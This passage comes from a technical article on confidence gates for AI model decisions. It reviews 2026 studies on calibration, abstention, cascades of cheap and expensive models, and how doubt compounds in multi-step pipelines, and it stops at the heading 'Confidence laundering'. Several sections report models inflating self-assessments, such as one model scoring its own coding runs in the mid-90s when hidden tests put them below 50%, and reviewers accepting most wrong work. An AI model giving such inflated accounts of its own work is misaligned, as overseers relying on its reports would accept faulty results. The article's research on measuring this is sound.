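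Kumaran repeated the comparison with four models that reason at length before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen 3 with reasoning switched on. These models also took two harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The decision-truth gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-test pairs, with a median of 0.16.

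Token probability lost its advantage here, and stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of the seven pairs that had both signals. By the time a model has finished a long piece of reasoning, it often gives almost all the probability to one option, so the probabilities barely reflect how doubtful the question was. To get usable values for two of the tests, Kumaran had to cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and ask for an answer there. Replacing stated confidence with token probability therefore won't always help. The residual analysis is also less convincing for these models, because subtracting a poor measure of correctness leaves much of the information about correctness behind.

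The last part of the study examines Gemma 4's activations, the internal values that each layer passes to the next. A simple classifier read the activations just after the model's answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. It predicted whether the model would later abstain or stand by its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The same method predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.68 when applied at the end of the question, before the answer. Most of what makes the model stand by an answer seems to form once it has given one.

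Kumaran tested for cause and effect by steering the model, or adding a chosen pattern to its activations as it runs. The pattern was the difference between the average activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran built a similar pattern for token-probability confidence and removed the overlap between the two. Steering Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence with what remained made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers without steering.

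So an internal state specific to stated confidence can change the decision. That state probably also produces the written number. The experiment covers only one model, because in Gemma 3 the two patterns were too similar to separate.

### Is the number a summary of the reasoning?

At the refund desk, a doubt expressed in the justification, such as the missing delivery date, can stop a payment only if it also lowers the stated confidence.

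In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much the confidence stated by vision-language models, which take both images and text, depends on the rest of the response. They used two small Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, before and after training meant to improve calibration. They split each response into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer, then swapped one part for a different version and measured how the model's probabilities for each confidence score from 0 to 10 changed. The table gives the share of swaps that barely changed these probabilities in the smaller model.

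| Part replaced | Before calibration training | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82% to 90% |
| Reasoning | 18% to 23% | 34% to 48% |
| Answer | 58% to 72% | 78% to 89% |

("Almost no difference" here means a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at most 0.1, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.)

The reasoning had the most influence on the confidence scores. In the untrained model, replacing it changed the scores noticeably about four times in five. Replacing the answer usually left the scores nearly unchanged, even though a confidence rating is supposed to be about the answer.

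A noticeable change in confidence can still be small or go the wrong way, so Yang and colleagues planted single errors, such as a wrong count or a faulty calculation, and compared the model's confidence in the correct and flawed versions. Averaged over the three parts, a planted error lowered confidence by 5 to 8 points out of 100. At the refund desk, a drop of that size would take a score of 92 to between 84 and 87, which the gate would catch. A score of 98 would fall to between 90 and 93 and still pass.

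They also hid growing shares of the model's own response from it before asking for its confidence. The rating fell a little as they hid up to three-quarters, then rose again when they hid everything. A fully hidden response is an odd input, and the model may fall back on a habitual high number. Still, a rating that is just as high without the reasoning can't be much of a measure of that reasoning. The models' own hesitations didn't systematically lower their confidence either. In the smaller untrained model, 78.5% of phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" moved it by no more than 2 points.

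The calibration training still improved the usual measures. In the smaller model, it reduced the average ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 and raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.76. The stated confidence became a much better signal for a gate while depending less on what the model had just written. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty. On questions of mixed difficulty, that would presumably raise AUROC too.

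At the refund desk, such a confidence score could reflect that damage claims are usually easy and late returns usually hard. A threshold on it would lower the average error rate. But the score might not account for the missing delivery date in this order, so the next step in the pipeline shouldn't take a 92 as a sign that the reasoning behind this refund is sound. If doubts in the text should affect the payment, the next step has to receive the text, or something has to read it first.

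These are small models working mostly on mathematical problems with images, and other models' stated confidence does depend on their reasoning. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two text models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. But the two models were reasoning in order to estimate the probability of something external, such as whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf, whereas Yang and colleagues asked for confidence in an existing answer.

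### Does the model act on its own number?

If stated confidence reflects readiness to commit, a developer might expect to be able to skip the gate, tell the model the penalty for a mistake and let it decide when to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

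RiskEval gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty, λ, for a wrong answer. The penalty ranged from 0 to 100, and the models had to give a confidence value with each answer. The prompt stated the penalty but not the minimum confidence that justifies answering, λ/(1 + λ). The models had to work out for themselves that a penalty of 10, for example, means answering only when at least 91% sure.

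The models kept answering almost everything, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low made almost no difference. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, which is useful for a gate because the code can use the same stated confidence at any stakes.

Wang and colleagues then let outside code decide. For every answer, the code compared the stated confidence with the correct threshold and abstained if it was too low. These are the results for five of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above:

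| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when code decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

(The scores are points per question divided by one plus the penalty, which keeps them between −1 and 1.)

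The code improved every model's score, often by a lot. But all ten gated scores were still below zero, and a program that never answers scores zero, so the best policy on these questions, at these penalties, was to ignore the models.

GPT-5-nano comes closest to zero mainly because its stated confidence is so low that the code rejects most of its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the code let almost none of its answers through, so its gated score at the same penalties was 0.000. Qwen3-Next stated 94% confidence on average while getting most HLE questions wrong, so many of its errors passed. The gains on HLE therefore show that abstaining is better than answering badly, but they don't by themselves show that stated confidence is higher when an answer is right.

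Results were better on easier questions. On GPQA Diamond, three of the ten gated scores at high penalties were slightly above zero, and the highest was 0.007. Even a perfect model can score only 0.09 at a penalty of 10, and less at higher penalties. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models were nearly always right, so the gate could improve their scores very little. It slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score by rejecting correct answers that the model had rated too low.

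### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also from Google DeepMind, seems to contradict RiskEval. The researchers gave GPT-4o factual questions with four possible answers, a fifth option to abstain, and a prompt that urged caution. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence, which they had measured earlier from token probabilities without offering the fifth option, predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. When they steered Gemma 3 from low to high confidence, its abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%.

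Internal confidence affects whether a model answers, but doesn't make it good at deciding when to answer. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. When allowed to abstain, it answered only 43.4% of them and still got nearly a third of those wrong.

In another part of the study, the researchers prompted the models to estimate their chance of being right, without writing it down, and to abstain if it was below a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose from 0 to 100, but the thresholds at which they switched from answering to abstaining did not match their confidence. On questions where its token-probability confidence was 80%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma 3 hardly responded to the wording that worked for the other models, so the researchers generated twenty paraphrases and used the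 one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100. A developer who puts a threshold in a prompt may not know whether the model will respond to their wording.

Including a threshold in the prompt can also affect the confidence being measured. When the researchers measured GPT-4o's token-probability confidence with the threshold already in the prompt, confidence had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, while the threshold had a correlation of only 0.11. When they measured confidence before adding the threshold, the correlations were −0.69 for confidence and 0.63 for the threshold. They conclude that the later confidence already reflects the decision. This is partly arithmetic, because the probabilities of the four answers and the abstain option add up to 100%, so a high probability of abstaining leaves less for the answers.

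This finding is about token probabilities, and the stated confidence in RiskEval hardly changed with the penalty. Still, a pipeline might as well leave the threshold out of the prompt that asks for confidence, since doing so has no downside.

Even when the prompt gives no threshold, a model that states its confidence after reasoning may have already made its choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, fetch a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

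Okcu and colleagues also used the model's activations to estimate its beliefs about the state of the grid, then compared its moves with the best ones given those beliefs. The value lost through moves inconsistent with the estimated beliefs fell by more than 40% after reasoning, though the beliefs became vaguer. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The study didn't test confidence gates, but a refund model could similarly report that a delivery date is missing and still approve the refund.

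### Should the model or the pipeline apply the threshold?

Stronger models may be getting better at this. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models decisions about kidney-disease screening, the werewolf game and the results of social-science experiments. They described each decision in three equivalent ways: as a probability threshold, as the relative severity of the two kinds of error, and as a bet. For example, a threshold of 33% is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

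Of the three models compared in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds and behaved almost the same way however the choice was described. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further from the thresholds and behaved inconsistently across descriptions. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for acting when the prompt called the choice a bet. For the best of the nine models, a single stated probability captured more than 90% of what all the model's other responses revealed about its decisions.

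This suggests that language models won't always be as rigid as they were in RiskEval. GPT-5.6 Terra could turn penalties into a threshold, which Wang and colleagues' models failed to do. But the instructed thresholds ran only from 5% to 33%, far below the 91% or more that a heavy penalty requires. The probabilities were also about patients, players and experiments, not the model's own answers. A model that acts sensibly on a 20% chance of kidney disease may still answer a question when it is 85% sure and the threshold is 91%.

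Together, the experiments suggest that confidence influences whether a model answers or abstains, but that the confidence level at which it switches depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o abstained too readily when the prompt warned of unanswerable questions and listed abstaining as an option. In RiskEval, most models hardly ever abstained. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. One used single-digit answers and the other mostly free text, they tested different models, and only one ever stated a threshold.

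The comparison with the threshold belongs in code, however this question is resolved. Code can check whether the order is for a $40 kettle or a $900 sofa, and it applies a threshold of 0.96 exactly. A developer can also change the threshold without searching for a new prompt.

The best argument for letting the model decide is that it may have information that its stated confidence leaves out. In Kumaran's test of Gemma 4, the activations after the answer predicted the model's decision better than all the confidence measures combined, by about 0.12 in AUROC, but they predicted correctness only about as well as those measures did. At least in that model, the extra information was about what the model would decide, and it gave almost no further help in telling whether the answer was right.

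## How well do confidence gates work in tests?

Results vary widely. In one test from 2026, a gate on stated confidence nearly matched the accuracy of an expensive model at about a quarter of the cost. In another, coding agents were almost as confident in patches that failed as in patches that worked, so no confidence threshold would have made it safe to accept their work unchecked.

### Scoring students' explanations

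Khan Academy, an online education non-profit, has high-school students solve a math problem and then discuss their reasoning with a chatbot. A separate model reads the conversation and decides whether the student met a criterion in the scoring rubric. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested whether a cheap model could make most of these decisions and pass the rest to an expensive one.

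The test used 1,200 conversations about four problems, which gave 2,100 yes-or-no decisions. Three expert raters judged each decision, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The cheap model returned JSON with brief reasoning, then its verdict, then a probability from 0 to 100 that the verdict was correct. Burleigh ran the cheap and expensive models on every decision and simulated a gate at each threshold from 0.01 to 0.99.

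The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. Students met the criterion in a quarter of cases, so a scorer that marked every case "not met" would match the raters 75% of the time and still have a kappa of zero. A scorer that marked a random quarter of cases "met" would match them in 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched them in 91.7%, so its kappa was about (91.7 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement.

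| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 nano | 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Expensive model | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 3.1 Pro |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Distinct confidence values | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Chosen threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Decisions escalated | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, cheap model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
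| Kappa, expensive model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Saving over expensive model | 76% | 49% | 81% |

For each pair, Burleigh looked for the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the expensive model's. Burleigh found one for the Claude and GPT cascades but not for the Gemini cascade.

The Claude gate escalated only 139 decisions, or 7% of the total, but closed about half of the gap between Haiku and Opus. Escalating a random 7% would have closed about 7% of it. Haiku's kappa was 0.211 on the escalated decisions and 0.831 on the rest. The escalated decisions were hard for Opus too, which reached a kappa of 0.471 on them. They were probably also hard for people, since Haiku's average confidence was 91% when the three raters agreed and 83% when they split.

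Gemini Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, which left very few possible thresholds for the gate. A threshold of 0.99 escalated 13% of decisions. The rest had a confidence of 0.99 or 1.00, and no threshold in the test could catch the errors among them without escalating every decision.

Even so, the Gemini gate closed about 60% of the gap between its two models and reached the same kappa as Haiku alone, for roughly $1.10 per thousand decisions instead of $1.64. The GPT cascade passed Burleigh's test, but it cost about $3.50 per thousand and had a lower kappa than Haiku alone, although the confidence intervals overlap. Switching to a better cheap model would have helped more than adding a gate to GPT-5.4 nano.

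Burleigh chose the thresholds on the same 2,100 decisions used to score the cascades, which can inflate their scores. To check for this, Burleigh repeatedly chose the threshold on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth. Average kappa hardly changed, and was 0.804 for the Claude cascade. But every fifth contained the same four problems, so the check is weak evidence of how the threshold would do on new ones. The Claude cascade's loss against Opus is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.039 to a gain of 0.005.

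Tuning on the test data can matter much more than it did here. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a cascade for checking factual claims. It scored 75.8 when its threshold was tuned on the same 495 claims it was tested on, and 74.1 when the threshold was tuned on held-out portions of the data. The expensive model alone scored 73.8, so most of the cascade's apparent lead came from tuning on the test claims.

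### Coding agents that assess their own patches

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial changes to real software projects. A second agent running the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. The researchers asked for estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after the patch was finished. In one version of the final review, they told the agent to look for bugs first.

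| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC a quarter of the way through | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| AUROC halfway | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC three-quarters of the way | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
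| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models gave slightly better estimates before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. On one task in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure it could find the right setting name. After seeing the patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, though, the difference between the two sets of estimates could be chance. The 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 is 0.50 to 0.75.

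Drops in confidence during a run were no more useful. Opus's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% between the first and last checkpoints, but it fell slightly more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). A gate that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that went on to succeed.

Asking for bugs made all three models less overconfident but raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. It lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so it didn't help distinguish them. It lowered Gemini's and Opus's estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

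Recalibration improved GPT's calibration much more than the bug-hunting prompt did. Platt scaling, the log-odds correction that Shen used for small-model certificates, reduced the ECE of the ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01, while the prompt reduced it only to 0.30. But Platt scaling kept the patches in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stayed at 0.58.

### What an automatic gate would do with these estimates

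Across the three models, 216 of the 300 patches failed. In the ordinary review, 72% of the failed patches received an estimate of at least 70%, so a pipeline that merged every patch with an estimate that high would merge about 156 bad patches. Even if it also merged all 84 good ones, 65% of the merged patches would be bad. With the bug-hunting prompt, 45% of the failed patches received an estimate that high, so the pipeline would merge about 97 bad patches, and at least 54% of the merged patches would be bad.

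After recalibration, by contrast, a gate at 70% would merge almost nothing. GPT's estimates would centre on its true success rate of 35%, and because their AUROC is 0.58, they would sit close together. Most would fall between about 23% and 48% if the scores of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width. The calibrated estimates correctly indicate that the patches generally need review, but they identify few that don't need it.

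The developer could lower the threshold until the gate merged, say, the most confident fifth of patches. Under the same bell-curve assumption, these are the approximate shares of merged patches that would work:

| Signal used by the gate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random fifth) | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 49% | 25% | 42% |
| Ordinary review | 44% | 23% | 32% |
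| Bug-hunting review | 41% | 28% | 42% |

Recalibrating the ordinary review wouldn't change its row in the table. In practice, Gemini gave so many estimates near 100% that the gate would have to choose partly at random. None of these signals gets the success rate above 50%.

### Why the results differ

The scoring models' confidence was better at separating right decisions from wrong ones, but the models were also right far more often. If Opus's estimates had Haiku's AUROC of 0.857, the same calculation gives a success rate of about 72% for the most confident fifth of patches. That would be a big improvement, but more than a quarter of the merged patches would still be bad. If Haiku's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55, about 93% of its most confident decisions would still be right, because it is right 92% of the time overall.

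The better AUROC is probably due partly to the task. A model scoring a student can read the whole conversation and the rubric. Whether a patch works depends on what happens when the program runs, and Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers couldn't run it.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found a similar divide when they tested JEV, a cheap commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. JEV was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra when the verdict was apparent from the text, as in judging chat quality. It was 7 to 28 points less accurate when judging required expert knowledge or reasoning, as in mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.88 on RewardBench, where most verdicts are apparent from the text, and 0.73 on JudgeBench, where many require expert knowledge or reasoning.

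Tools also affect confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in every set-up, so an increase can't reflect better answers.

| Test | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
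| Web search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Running code, AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. According to Xuan and colleagues, this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. This might also explain why a finished patch reassures a reviewer who can only read it.

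The search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool. Even with code, average confidence in wrong answers was at least 87%, high enough to pass many gates. Where a coding pipeline has tests, it would do better to gate on their results than to rely on running them to lower the model's stated confidence.

### Trained confidence tokens

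A model can also learn to produce a confidence signal made for routing. For their Self-REF method, Chuang and colleagues added two tokens to a model's vocabulary, one meaning "confident" and the other "unconfident". They had the model answer training questions, attached the "confident" token to right answers and the "unconfident" token to wrong ones, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both.

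The next test used a cascade of Llama 3 8B and the larger Llama 3 70B. The table shows the share of questions the cascade had to send to the 70B model to match that model's accuracy, so lower is better.

| Confidence signal | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Token probability after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Trained confidence tokens | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

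(MMLU covers many academic subjects, OpenbookQA elementary science, GSM8K school mathematics and MedQA medical exams.)

On two of the four tests, the stated number didn't help with routing, because the cascade had to send every question to the larger model. Some of Self-REF's advantage over the stated number comes from fine-tuning, which can improve the small model's answers as well as its confidence. The second row partly controls for this, and the trained tokens still do better than it on all four tests, though only slightly on GSM8K.

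The method with the best routing didn't always have the best calibration. On GSM8K, the trained tokens needed the fewest escalations of the five methods tested but had the worst Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong). The tokens also worked less well on unfamiliar material. After training on OpenbookQA, the small Llama model had to escalate about 70% of MMLU questions instead of 39%.

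These models are old, and the method requires access to a model's weights, so developers who only have access through a commercial interface can't use it. The stated confidence numbers came from prompting alone, and newer models may give much better numbers when prompted.

### Models released since mid-2026

Some newer models are much better calibrated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. Among the models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. The July models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better.

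*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that Claude models are similarly cautious when they try to name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27.0% of the time with an average confidence of 17.5%. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with an average confidence of 43%.

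But good calibration on one task doesn't carry over to others. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well on portraits, was badly overconfident in three other tests.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each, and had them return an answer and a confidence in JSON. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90, so a gate at 90 would have accepted them all, though 82.9% were right. Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers at least 90, and 94.8% of those were right, so the same gate would have accepted 79% of its answers and cut its error rate from 10.6% to 5.2%. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, for example because of date formats, so the true error rates are probably lower.

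Overconfidence was far greater on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its estimates averaged 61.7% on the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, but it resolved nine of them, or 10.3%.

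However, the estimates were useful for choosing which problems to try first, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A gate could use the estimates to allocate a fixed amount of computation well, even though they implied about 54 solved problems and the model solved only 9.

*AgentTime* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its coding work, scoring several of its own runs in the mid-90s when hidden tests put them below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points. So a confidence threshold that suits one of these models would accept too much or too little from the other.

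A reviewer's accept-or-reject verdict isn't much safer than its stated confidence. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Fable 5 accepted 98.8% of correct work but also 92.9% of wrong work. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter but no better at telling the two apart, accepting 41.6% of correct work and 40.4% of wrong work. Opus 5.5 did best of the ten reviewers but still accepted 77.0% of wrong work.

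GPT-6 Astra did far better as a judge in Li and colleagues' tests, where it wrote a probability for each possible verdict. The AUROC was 0.89 on RewardBench, 0.91 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval, which asks whether an answer is supported by evidence. The JudgeBench result is striking because many of those questions need real working out. It also shows that the divide between reading and deriving is less of an obstacle for a stronger model. (On questions whose answers the judges couldn't check against any reference, the models in the test were near chance but still had average confidences above 90%.)

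How well a confidence gate works may depend more on the kind of material than on the choice of model. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence among specialised judging models, and the model accounted for 15%. GPT-6 Luna's AUROC averaged 0.67 in the same paper. On one type of hallucination, Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

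### Gates with fixed thresholds and proper baselines

Tests are most convincing when researchers set the confidence threshold before seeing the results. Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs of answers, then tested it on 1,610 new pairs. The cascade kept the verdict of JEV, the weaker judge, when JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, and sent the other 31.5% of pairs to GPT-6 Astra. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much. It was more accurate than GPT-6 Astra because the two judges made different mistakes and JEV's confidence tended to be low when it was wrong.

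The same procedure was less reliable with other models. When Gemini 3 Flash was the first judge and stated its own confidence, 80% of its JudgeBench verdicts passed the chosen threshold, which lowered accuracy on that benchmark by 4.4 points. With GPT-4.1 mini as the first judge, accuracy stayed within a point of GPT-6 Astra's, but only because the cascade escalated 92% of JudgeBench pairs, so it saved less than 2% of the cost. The procedure failed even with JEV when GPT-5.6 Sol was the fallback. It chose a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the thresholds came from JudgeBench.

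A later live test used 100 labelled pairs from each of two new workloads and a stricter rule that allowed for sampling error. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly on 570 new pairs, but it escalated 74% of them and saved only about a quarter of the cost.

A good average can also hide serious mistakes. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a gate with a threshold of 0.70, fixed in advance, accepted 67% of decisions. Of those, 86% were correct, clearly more than if the same number had been escalated at random. But some of the accepted errors were security decisions with a recalibrated confidence of exactly 1.0, so no threshold could have caught them.

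Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, argue that random escalation is too weak a baseline on its own. Agreement among a small model's repeated answers looked promising as a signal on arithmetic problems, but a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations did just as well without calling any model. On GSM8K, however, the agreement signal had an AUROC of 0.871 and clearly beat a measure of question difficulty.

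The same problem can affect stated confidence. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), a gate based on MedGemma's confidence in its readings of tissue images did worse than a rule based only on the model's past reliability for each tissue type. Burleigh doesn't report such a comparison, so some of Haiku's success could come from stating lower confidence on the harder of the seven scoring criteria. A fixed rule that escalated all scores on those criteria might have caught some of the same errors.

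Pishehvar and colleagues also point out that producing the confidence signal can cost more than it saves. If a gate needs k answers from the small model and escalates a share r of cases, it saves money only when an answer from the large model costs more than k / (1 − r) times as much as one from the small model. With ten Haiku answers per decision, Khan Academy would have paid about $16 per thousand decisions, more than the $9.49 for using Opus every time. Stated confidence needs only one answer, which is largely why the Claude cascade was so cheap.

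Even a gated pipeline that is as accurate as the stronger model it escalates to may leave many errors in place. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the fallback judges repeated 80% to 93% of JEV's highest-confidence errors, depending on the scoring task. A gate would keep those verdicts because of their high confidence, but escalating them would have corrected few.

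## What happens to doubt between automated steps?

So far the refund desk has made one decision per request. Suppose the shop splits the work into three steps. The first reads the customer's message and works out what went wrong, the second checks the order against the 30-day window, and the third sets the amount to pay. Each step states its confidence and has its own gate at 0.90. One request passes all three gates with a confidence of exactly 0.90 each time.

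The refund is right only if all three steps are right. If the stated confidence is accurate and errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Any of the gates would have stopped a single answer with a confidence of 0.73, but none of them checks the combined confidence against its threshold, so the code issues the refund.

If nobody knows how the errors are related, the arithmetic gives only a range. In 100 such requests, each step gets ten wrong. If all three steps fail on the same ten requests, 90 refunds are right. If they never fail on the same request, 30 refunds are wrong and 70 are right. Overconfidence makes the range both lower and wider:

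| True accuracy of each step | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

With a $50 loss for a wrong refund and a perfect reviewer at $2, the shop's threshold was 0.96. If three steps each use that threshold and their errors are independent, a request that just clears all three has an expected loss of about $5.76, almost three times the price of a review. Each step would need a threshold of about 0.987 for the whole chain to reach 0.96. A more cautious rule, which assumes nothing about how the errors are related, is to add up the doubts (one minus the confidence at each step) and pay the refund only if the total is at most 0.04.

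This arithmetic underestimates the reliability of some chains. A later step may catch an earlier mistake, or the mistake may not affect the outcome. For example, the first step might describe a cracked lid as dented, but the refund is the same for both.

It also depends on what each 0.90 refers to. The third step's number might be its confidence that the amount is right, assuming the earlier results are. If every step's number works this way, the combined confidence is exactly 0.729, however the errors are related. Or the number might be its confidence that the refund is right, already allowing for errors in the earlier steps. Multiplying would then count the earlier doubts twice. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) uses the term "structural flattening" for a handoff that keeps the uncertainty value but loses what it applies to.

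### Shared models and shared inputs

Errors in a pipeline are unlikely to be independent. If the same model runs all three steps and misreads a phrase in the returns policy once, it will probably misread it again. If the order record has the wrong delivery date, every step that uses the record will work from that wrong date. Steps also build on each other's output, so errors compound, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists among the main differences between agents and single answers. A step that was 90% accurate in tests on clean inputs may therefore do worse on inputs from the step before.

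Using different models helps only so far, since the fallback judges in the rubric-scoring tests repeated most of the first judge's highest-confidence errors.

Shared errors make a chain more likely to succeed when every step must be right. If three steps are each right 90% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.73 when their errors are independent, and it rises towards 0.90 as the errors fall on the same requests. But shared errors make a step that checks another less useful. If a decision step and a checking step each get 10% of cases wrong independently, only 1% of cases are errors that get past both. If they get the same cases wrong, that rises to 10%, and the check catches none of the decision step's errors.

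The shop can avoid guessing about dependence by auditing finished refunds, treating the whole chain as one decision. The sample sizes worked out for a single gate then still apply. This also avoids judging each step separately, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes may be impossible for lack of labels. But an audit gives only an average. To hold back one doubtful refund, the last gate needs information about doubts that arose two steps earlier.

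### Confidence laundering

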